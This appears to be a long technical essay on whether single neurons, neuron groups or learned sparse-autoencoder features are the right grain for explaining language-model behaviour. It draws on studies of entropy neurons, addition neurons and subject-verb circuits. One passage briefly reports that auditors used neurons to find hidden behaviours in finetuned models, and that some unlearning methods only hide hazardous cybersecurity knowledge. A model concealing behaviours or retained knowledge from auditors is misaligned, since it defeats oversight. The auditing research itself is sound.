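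After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. It then multiplies the result by a matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for each token. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these dimensions, so their output hardly affects the scores directly. But that output makes the stream larger, so the normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the scores shrink.

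For example, suppose the stream has length 10 and three tokens would get scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 per cent. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 in an ignored dimension at right angles to the stream. The length becomes √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20, so normalisation halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the model is less confident but still ranks the tokens in the same order.

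Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activations, once normally and once with the normalisation divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much, and in some cases nearly all, of the effect on the model's loss. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). In these models, the entropy neurons became inactive, as we would expect if they work by changing the divisor. GPT-2 XL's loss rose by only about 0.03, so a model can learn to do nearly as well without this mechanism.

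One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is a good candidate for a single-neuron explanation of why the model is only moderately confident, rather than very confident, when a passage repeats. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the neuron from rising above its average activation during repetition, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron is therefore necessary for much of the model's uncertainty. They also report that earlier researchers changed the entropy by raising the activations of such neurons, which is evidence of sufficiency.

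Entropy neurons may have more than one function. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and asked them to complete the same sentence. When they fixed twelve entropy neurons in the model Phi-1.5 at their average values, some of its answers changed to match the false statement. This happened to 2.5 per cent of the answers that had matched neither the statement nor what the model had learned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they ablated random neurons. Among answers that had matched what the model had learned, only 0.4 per cent changed, compared with 0.2 per cent for random neurons.

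Dividing every score by the same number can't change which is highest, unless the model adds a fixed bias afterwards. The switches in the top answer therefore probably come mostly from the neurons' small direct effects on the scores. These effects could serve a second function, suppressing copying, or they could be incidental and matter only when two answers are nearly tied.

### Searching for groups without choosing the behaviour first

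In all these cases, researchers began with a behaviour or a kind of neuron they wanted to find. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that matter together on many prompts, and only then asked what the groups do. They used 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, with some additions such as code and quiz questions.

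They first estimated how much each neuron affects the model's top prediction at the end of a prompt:

score = |activation × slope of ln p(top token) with respect to the activation|

If a neuron's activation is 2, and raising it by 0.1 would raise the log-probability by 0.03, the slope is 0.3 and the score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The score approximates how much the log-probability would change if they ablated the neuron. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

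A score based on slopes can miss redundant neurons. In the nine-neuron network, the readout for French is already at its maximum when all three French neurons are on. Small changes to any one of them don't change it, so all three would score zero. Real models rarely have such sharp limits, but redundant neurons could still score too low for the same reason.

Shilov and colleagues then built a graph that links two neurons if they often appear in the top five on the same prompts. Neurons that are important on many prompts will often appear together by chance, so the links depend on how far the count exceeds the number expected by chance. If two neurons each appear on 1,000 of a million prompts, for example, they would appear together about once by chance, so 50 joint appearances would be strong evidence of a connection. If each appeared on 100,000 prompts, they would appear together about 10,000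 times by chance, and 50 more would be within normal variation. The researchers kept a link only if the neurons appeared together at least five times and the count exceeded the number expected by chance by at least eight standard deviations.

The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into groups, which the researchers call communities. It rewards links within a group but applies a fixed penalty for every pair of neurons in it, so a higher penalty produces smaller, more tightly connected groups. The researchers used six penalties and combined the results, keeping groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which were among the most important on more than 20 per cent of prompts.

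Finally, they tested the groups on new prompts. They measured the effect of each intervention by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original probabilities p and its new probabilities q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(token) × ln[p(token) / q(token)]

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the model originally gives two tokens 90 and 10 per cent, a change to 70 and 30 gives a divergence of 0.12, and a change to 30 and 70 gives 0.79. For a group to count as explaining what a set of layers contributes to a prediction, it has to pass three tests in those layers:

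- **Group necessity:** D(p ‖ p with the group ablated) ≥ 0.7
- **Layer necessity:** D(p ‖ p with all MLP neurons in the layers ablated) ≥ 0.7
- **Sufficiency:** D(p ‖ p with all MLP neurons in the layers ablated except the group) ≤ 0.2

In the last two tests, the researchers also left the always-on neurons active. They included layer necessity because any group would pass the sufficiency test in a layer where ablating every neuron leaves the prediction unchanged.

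### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One of the groups makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound. This behaviour differs from that of the GPT-2 neuron, which helps choose the article itself. The group has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", at 75 per cent probability. Ablating the six neurons changes the top prediction to "crucial".

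Shilov and colleagues tested the group of six neurons on 8,000 random prompts that ended in "an". Ablating the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When they kept only the six and another four always-on neurons, ablating the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, the median was just 0.053. So the group passes both the necessity and the sufficiency tests by a wide margin. But ablating everything in the six layers except the always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15, which is less than ablating the six alone. Perhaps other neurons in those layers promote words that begin with consonants, and the six normally outweigh them.

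The group also seems to serve only one feature. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed the tests, 99.7 per cent ended in the article "an". Each neuron in the group could still serve other features by working with other neurons on other prompts. The group is also not always necessary, since the model can complete a common expression like "to give you an example" without it.

To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers ablated all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, again except the always-on ones, and then tried every combination of the six on 100 prompts.

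| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect on the model. The layer-14 neuron produces most of the effect when it acts alone, but even that neuron is replaceable. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. It resembles the redundancy in the nine-neuron network, except that here the neurons contribute unequally. An explanation that cites only the layer-14 neuron is too fine-grained, because it omits that other neurons could have produced the same effect.

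A less redundant group, with seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, copies names from earlier in the text. In one prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" when the name is due to appear again, but predicts "location" if the group is ablated. In the same kind of experiment as before, removing one layer-23 neuron raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This neuron is necessary when the rest of the MLP computation in those layers is missing, so it could be a good single-neuron explanation of why the model copied a name rather than continuing with an ordinary noun. But if it helps to copy many different names, it can't explain why the model wrote "Delta" rather than some other name in the text.

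### How many predictions do small groups explain?

On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least one group of neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure is 8.7 per cent if the same group has to pass in at least four layers at once, and 3.3 per cent if it has to pass in at least twelve. With much smaller groups, of at most 16 neurons each, the figure for at least one layer is still 6.7 per cent.

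Shilov and colleagues compare the 10.3 per cent with a random baseline of 3 per cent, but the baseline comes from a separate run with one million prompts. In that run, they took the groups that explained at least one prompt and shuffled neurons among them within each layer, so each group kept its size and its layers. The shuffled groups explained 2.91 per cent of about 852,000 prompts, while the original groups explained 9.94 per cent, which is the right figure to compare with the baseline.

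The baseline is well above zero partly because thousands of groups can pass on each prompt, in many different sets of layers. The baseline may also include some real effects. A group can pass in a single layer, where it may have only one neuron. If that neuron is enough to account for what the layer contributes, a shuffled group that contains it may pass for the same reason. We therefore can't subtract 3 from 10 and treat the rest as real effects. The baseline also applies only to coverage of at least one layer, and passing in twelve layers at once should be less likely by chance.

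The true figure could be higher than 10.3 per cent. The search may have missed a group because its behaviour was rare in the prompts, the scores missed its neurons, or the algorithm split them across different groups. At each setting, Leiden assigns a neuron to only one group, even if the model uses that neuron in several. The search also covered only the last position in each prompt, so it would miss a mechanism in which some neurons read a number at an earlier position and others add it at the end.

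The groups also don't fully explain the prompts they cover. A group that passes in one layer accounts only for what that layer's MLP contributes at the last position. The attention blocks and the other layers still run normally, and most of the prediction may depend on them. Even twelve layers are fewer than half of the model's 32. The sufficiency test also allows some error, such as the change from 90 to 70 per cent in the earlier example.

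### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a small group of neurons that performs a more complex computation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February, rather than moving six places around a circle of twelve months. It uses the same method for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

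To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. They then selected the neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie mostly or partly along those directions:

(length of the part of v along those directions) / (length of v) > 0.4

This gave 28 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the layer. Ablating them lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Ablating all the other MLP neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 per cent. Most of the errors after this second ablation came from sums of two large numbers, so the 28 probably exclude some neurons that help with these.

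The neurons fall into clusters that work like dials with different periods. A dial with period 10 shows the last digit of the sum, and one with period 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even. Other dials have periods 5, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the dial with period 5 should point to 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Each neuron contributes an arrow whose length depends on its activation, and the arrows in a cluster add up to one that points to the right place on the dial.

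A single neuron is usually too fine a grain for explaining the sum, because it can move the stream only along a line, while a position on a dial requires two dimensions. Odd and even are an exception, since two opposite points fit on one line. The model has two neurons for this, with nearly identical effects per unit of activation in the directions that carry the answer. One of them always has a negative activation, so the two push in opposite directions. Ablating just these two neurons shifts probability towards neighbouring answers, such as from 22 to 21 or 23.

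The 28 neurons would look polysemantic if we sorted the texts that activate them by topic, because they respond to months, weekdays and times of day. But when we explain addition, they serve one feature. They don't fully explain the model's answers about months, which are often wrong when it has to count past the end of the year. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the model's internal state from prompts it had answered wrongly into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. To explain those mistakes, we have to look at how later layers convert the sum to a month.

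In the scoring method of Shilov and colleagues, the top 40 neurons for addition included 17 of the 28 that Feucht and colleagues had identified. The method also recovered 14 of their 15 neurons for weekdays. This agreement between the two methods is useful, although both teams are largely from Goodfire and share some members.

### When is a small group a proportionate cause?

A group of neurons can be necessary for a behaviour without explaining it. In LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that takes images and text, ablating the same five neurons makes the model output only the end-of-text marker, whatever the image shows, according to *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025). *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes similar groups in other models, where removing any one neuron does little but removing the whole group causes a collapse. Such neurons are necessary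 for everything the model does, so they don't explain why it gave one answer rather than another.

As with the John neuron, whether a group is proportionate depends mainly on the contrast we want to explain.

| Neurons | A contrast they help explain | A contrast they don't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Six neurons for the word after "an" | "Essential" rather than "crucial" | "Essential" rather than "important" |
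| Two odd–even neurons | 22 rather than 23 | 22 rather than 24 |
| The GPT-2 entropy neuron | 67 per cent confidence rather than 87 | One top prediction rather than another |
| Five neurons in LLaVA | Working output rather than collapse | One description of an image rather than another |

The group also has to stay the same across contexts. The six neurons for "an" largely meet this condition, since they worked on most of the 8,000 random prompts, whatever the topic.

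An explanation should also specify how the neurons in a group combine. For "an", several combinations of the six are enough. For copying, we can single out the layer-23 neuron, because the group fails without it. A single neuron is proportionate only in unusual cases, where nothing else can do its work in the circumstances we are considering and the contrast depends on a quantity that can vary along one dimension, such as the model's confidence.

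### Do frequent computations with exact answers get their own neurons?

Shilov and colleagues speculate that some behaviours depend on so few neurons because reserving neurons for one function reduces interference from other functions, although it uses up capacity. They suggest this could be worthwhile for a computation that the model performs often and must get exactly right, such as closing a bracket. This explanation fits the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, in which the most important features were the last to share a dimension and sharing did more harm when features were common.

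The kinds of behaviour they found only partly support the idea. They had a language model classify 5,281 groups from one of the six searches, so some of the labels may be wrong.

| Behaviour | Share of groups (%) | Share of explained prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3 | 31.3 |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Formatting | 9.3 | 19.4 |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0 | 3.0 |
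| Completing parts of words | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Grammar | 2.9 | 15.3 |
| Other | 5.3 | 2.5 |

Grammar and formatting fit the idea that one neuron or a few explain behaviours that are frequent and exact, since they come up constantly and often allow only one correct form. Groups of neurons that promote the vocabulary of football or abstract algebra fit less well, because those topics are much rarer and many words would be acceptable. Another group does little except make the word "fraction" less likely. The entity neurons that Yona and colleagues found are also hard to reconcile with the idea that frequency matters most, because any one person's name is rare in ordinary text. But such a name requires exact facts, so exactness may matter more than frequency.

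The method also favours frequent behaviours. It links two neurons only if they appear together at least five times, and only groups that explained at least ten prompts were classified. It could therefore miss a rare behaviour that has its own neurons.

Armstrong and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found neurons that specialise in a language or in code, but none that met the same standard for academic subjects, even though a probe could identify the subject from the model's activations with more than 85 per cent accuracy. They conclude that dedicated neurons form only for kinds of text that use largely separate sets of tokens, such as Chinese and English, and not for subjects such as biology and physics, which share most of their vocabulary. This could also explain why many small groups of neurons respond to a particular word or symbol. It doesn't explain the addition neurons,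 which the model uses for "August" as well as for "8".

Neither team varied the training data, so their results can't separate the effects of frequency, exactness and vocabulary. A better test would train small models on invented rules that differ in how common they are, whether they allow one answer or several, and whether they have their own tokens or share them. Researchers could then search for each rule's neurons with the same number of test prompts, so that common rules would not be easier to find just because they had more prompts.

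## Do learned features explain better than neurons?

A neuron is a disproportionate cause if another variable would explain the behaviour better. The usual candidates are learned features, which are the units of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Researchers have rarely compared these units with neurons on equal terms. Arora and colleagues note that recent work on circuits had not used neuron activations as a baseline, so nobody knew how much learned features added.

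### Agreement between subject and verb

Arora and colleagues made the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, on subject–verb agreement. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and has to prefer "are" to "is". Some sentences have another noun between the subject and the verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the right verb is "does", although the nearest noun is plural. Each sentence is paired with one that needs the other form of the verb. The researchers used 300 pairs to choose the units of a circuit and 40 other pairs to test the circuit.

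Their measure, m, is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong form. They ablated units by setting them to their average activations, and calculated two ratios:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(no units)] / [m(all units) − m(no units)]

completeness = [m(all units except the circuit) − m(no units)] / [m(all units) − m(no units)]

Suppose the right verb outscores the wrong one by 4 points in the intact model, by 3.6 when only the circuit works normally, by 0.2 when only the rest of the model does, and by 0 when no part does. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. The two ratios are graded versions of the tests for sufficiency and necessity.

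Earlier comparisons of this kind treated the entries of the MLP block's output as neurons. This output is the vector a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … that the block adds to the stream, and like the stream, it has no privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues used the activations a₁, a₂, … instead, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from comparing them with arbitrary coordinates.

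The rest came from how the units were chosen. The standard method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on the twin sentence to its value on the original, and averages the slope of m along the way. Because this is slow, and noisy in deep models, Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the network because it treats parts of each nonlinear function as constants. For example, SiLU(3) is 3 × 0.953. RelP holds the 0.953 fixed, so an input of 3 gets credit for 2.86, which is the output. The true slope is 1.09, which would give the input credit for 3.26. Where the network multiplies two numbers, as in a gated neuron, RelP gives half the credit to each. The credits therefore add up to the same total in every layer. The researchers used this simplified calculation only to choose units, and tested the circuits on the original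 model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and SAE features no longer had an advantage. The 200 are a tiny fraction of the model's neurons, and may include the same neuron at more than one token. Neurons also did well when the researchers chose them without the twin sentences, which matters because many interesting behaviours have no ready-made twin sentence for comparison.

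### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked a chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. An automatic search found 257 neurons for the Dallas question, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, one each for Texas, Dallas, the idea of a state, the idea of a capital, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six groups using learned features in a different model.

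The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer as the group's description suggested. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

Scaling a single neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal activation was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. The neuron helps to explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Texas", but not why it answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", because it has the same effect for every state.

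The simplified version of this circuit contains fewer than a tenth of the neurons that the search found. The other 234 also scored highly, so a complete explanation would have to include what they do.

### What a tie in size says about grain

On subject–verb agreement, a circuit of neurons doesn't need far more units than a circuit of features. It should if neurons were arbitrary mixtures and every feature were scattered over many of them, so this result removes one reason to prefer features. If anything, the comparison favored SAEs, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error (the part of the activations that the SAE fails to capture) as a unit, even though nobody can interpret it.

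The tie doesn't show that either basis has the right grain. The choice between "is" and "are" depends only on whether the subject is plural, so the ideal variable would have just two values. Two hundred neurons, or a similar number of features, are much finer-grained than that. Some of these units may help to find the subject in a complicated sentence, but others may duplicate one another.

Faithfulness and completeness also don't test whether a circuit's neurons serve only one feature. A neuron in the agreement circuit could also help process recipes without affecting either score, since the test sentences contain no recipes. Agreement is also a frequent behaviour with one right answer, and such behaviours are the most likely to have their own neurons, like the choice of word after "an". Features might still explain rarer behaviours better than neurons do.

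Counting units also leaves out how they work together. When Arora and colleagues kept only the strongest connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80 per cent. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The faults of learned features

An explanation that relies on an SAE leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the loss can be large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a case in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million units. The altered model predicted text no better than GPT-4 had after 10 per cent of its training.

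Splitting bears more directly on grain, because enlarging a dictionary often replaces a broad unit with several narrower ones. A unit for French might be replaced by units for French recipes, French contracts and French poetry. In the extreme, as Braun and colleagues point out, a dictionary could have a separate unit for every text in the training set. "French recipe" is related to "French" as scarlet is to red, so a split unit can be too fine in Yablo's sense. By choosing the size of the dictionary, the researcher helps to set the grain of the explanation.

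Absorption is a related fault. Suppose a dictionary has one unit for words that begin with "s" and another for the word "short". Because training rewards the dictionary for using few units at a time, the "short" unit may also encode the first letter, leaving the general unit off for that word. Anyone who relied on the general unit to detect words beginning with "s" would miss an arbitrary set of them.

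A feature with a clear meaning may not be something the model learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as features from trained models. A random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, so an SAE can find a clear feature for "Tuesday" even though the network does nothing useful with it.

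### What people recognise in images

People find learned units easier to recognise than neurons, at least in image classifiers. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested 481 people on units from two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, whereas a single person rated the units in Bricken and colleagues' study. The 481 participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit, next to nine others for contrast, and then picked which of two new images belonged with the first nine.

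To find a learned unit to compare with each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most strongly, learned a dictionary of ten units from the whole layer's activations, and chose the unit that was most often the most active on those images. Participants did consistently better with the learned units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

Colin and colleagues also measured how widely each learned unit is spread over the neurons of its layer. If the layer has p neurons and the unit gives them the weights d₁, d₂ and so on, none of them negative, then

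alignment = [√p − (sum of the weights) / √(sum of their squares)] / (√p − 1)

Alignment ranges from 0, for a unit spread evenly over all the neurons, to 1, for a unit that coincides with a single neuron. In the nine-neuron network, the French feature gives equal weight to three neurons, so its alignment is (3 − 1.73) / 2, or about 0.63. The learned units in ResNet50 were less aligned with neurons than those in VGG16. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16, but the researchers saw this only when they compared the two networks by their learned units.

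This is direct evidence that some networks spread recognisable patterns over several neurons. But the networks are not language models, and participants judge a unit only by the images that excite it. A participant who saw cats' faces and the fronts of cars might not notice the V shape that Cammarata thinks they share. Some neurons could therefore score poorly because people don't recognise the pattern they respond to, rather than because they respond to a mixture of patterns.

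### Detecting and steering

If learned features were the variables that a language model uses, we might expect them to work well for detecting properties of text and steering what the model writes. The evidence is mixed. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a strong multilingual classifier for toxic text made of a few SAE features, chosen just by finding those that fire more often on toxic text than on clean text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAE features in probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent gain over methods without them. In *AxBench*, a benchmark on two Gemma 2 models, simple baselines steered better than SAEs, and prompting did best.

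Using neurons requires no further training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open-weight models based on the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

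We learn little about the right grain from trained classifiers outperforming neurons, because a classifier can combine thousands of activations and exploit anything that happens to accompany harmful text, whether or not the model uses it. The steering result is more relevant because steering intervenes on the model. But steering tests only whether a direction is sufficient to change the model's behaviour, which may normally have a different cause.

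Neurons have a clearer advantage in explaining why a finetuned model behaves differently from the original. Ordinary finetuning keeps every neuron in place, so a researcher can compare the two versions neuron by neuron, whereas a dictionary learned from one version may not fit the other. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons help auditors discover hidden behaviours in finetuned models. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

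### Would perfect features be enough?

Even with a perfect dictionary, with one unit for each feature, researchers would still have to explain how the features affect one another. The residual stream makes this difficult. If one unit adds a vector v to the stream and a later unit reads the stream with weights w, the connection between them is w · v, which researchers call a virtual weight. Some virtual weights are interference weights, which come from accidental overlaps between directions. In 256 dimensions, the largest overlap between one direction and 4,096 random ones is usually more than 0.2, which could easily be mistaken for a real connection.

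Turner and colleagues demonstrated interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows the token "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Better features could not remove the problem, because the connection is between tokens, which are already known.

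Turner and colleagues scored every connection by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a sample of connections, they also measured helpfulness, or how much the loss rose when they removed the connection. The connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN". When they ranked the connections by effectiveness, "E" moved up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The most effective connections in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed further down the ranking.

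The model was still complex after interference was removed. The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 units and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all. Deleting the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only 0.01 but left about 99 million connections. They estimate that preserving 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take 2.4 per cent of the connections, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that the features were part of the reason, and that a different set of units would give a sparser description.

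Interference weights sometimes matter to an explanation. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread points out that they are real connections and mentions a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. If so, they may be the main cause of a strange mistake, even though they are unnecessary detail when we explain how a model normally completes a word.

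Turner and colleagues work at Anthropic, whose interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by decomposing them into components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now prioritises research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months, and describing models at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are largely practical, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models, so the change is not in itself evidence against features.

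### One direction with several effects

On the linear view of features, moving further along a feature's direction adds more of that feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found exceptions in common language models. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards one task, but adding them together steers the model towards a third, unrelated task.

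One could object that a search through thousands of dimensions will find odd vectors unrelated to a model's real features. Hewitt replies that vectors from SAEs are no more natural than vectors found by gradient descent, which steer better, and invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely.

One possible definition would include only the states that a model enters on ordinary text. A causal claim needs a stated range of cases anyway, and a direction could have one stable effect within that range even if it had other effects outside it. Hewitt's vector would then count against the linear view only if the model's own activations reached several of the four strengths. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, so we would have to check each one.

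The same problem applies to neurons, since a neuron's output vector is also a direction. Activating a neuron at ten times its normal level may not simply strengthen its normal effect. This is another reason for caution about the entity cells, which Yona and colleagues sometimes activated far more strongly than usual. But experimenters can easily record a neuron's normal range, so they can at least stay within it.

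### Pieces of weights

Neurons and SAE features divide up a model's activations, but Braun and colleagues divide up its weights. They wrote each weight matrix in a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model, apart from the embeddings, as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads one direction and writes another. The method is designed to make as few pieces as possible necessary for any given token, and to keep the model's behavior the same when an adversary switches off the unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly, in whatever combination does the most damage.

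The adversary discourages splitting one piece into many narrower ones. Suppose the method replaced one piece for French with ten narrow versions and marked only one as necessary for each text. The adversary could leave the other nine on, which would make the output far too large. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. In transcoders, it grew with dictionary size.

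The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and needed an average of 205 per token. That is fewer pieces than the 12,288 neurons in its MLP blocks, even though the pieces also cover attention. Linsefors cites this kind of count as evidence against superposition in MLP neurons.

The decomposition is not yet accurate, however. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. A more persistent adversary could still ruin the model's output. Compared with transcoders trained in the usual way, the pieces gave a better balance of accuracy and simplicity and were about as easy to interpret. The advantage in accuracy disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objectives.

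Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, keep the neuron but split its weights. Their method, ROTATE, works without running the model on any text. It calculates the score that a neuron's weight vector gives to each token in the vocabulary, then rotates the vector to make a few tokens stand out, with a penalty for moving far from the original. It measures how much they stand out by kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and about 1,000 if one token in a thousand scores 1 and the rest score 0. It then hides those tokens and repeats the search, 50 times for each vector. Each search produces what they call a vocabulary channel.

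Avrahamy and colleagues tested each channel by having a language model write texts that fitted its description, then checking whether these activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. Depending on the model and layer, 46 to 71 per cent of the channels passed. The SAE features closest to the neuron's weights passed in 33 to 49 per cent of cases, but those SAEs were trained to describe the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. Removing one channel from a neuron's weights suppressed the matching function and left the others intact.

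A channel is finer than a neuron, so the method helps only when an explanation needs the extra detail, as we saw when we split the John neuron. The channels also don't show that a neuron has 50 jobs, because the researchers chose how many searches to run.

### Models with fewer connections

Another approach is to change the model instead of the description. Turner and colleagues discuss work by Gao and colleagues, who train transformers in which most weights must be zero, then prune each model to isolate a circuit for a particular task. Sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models offer a better trade-off. Researchers have not yet scaled such models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

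Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the experiment and found small, easily interpreted circuits that could be unfaithful to what the model computes. Even a faithful circuit would describe only the sparse model, and an ordinary model might do the same task differently.

Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary models may be becoming sparser anyway. Mixture-of-experts routing enforces sparsity, and gated neurons may let a model hold more features without activating more neurons at once. If models are becoming sparser, neurons may become better units of explanation in newer ones.
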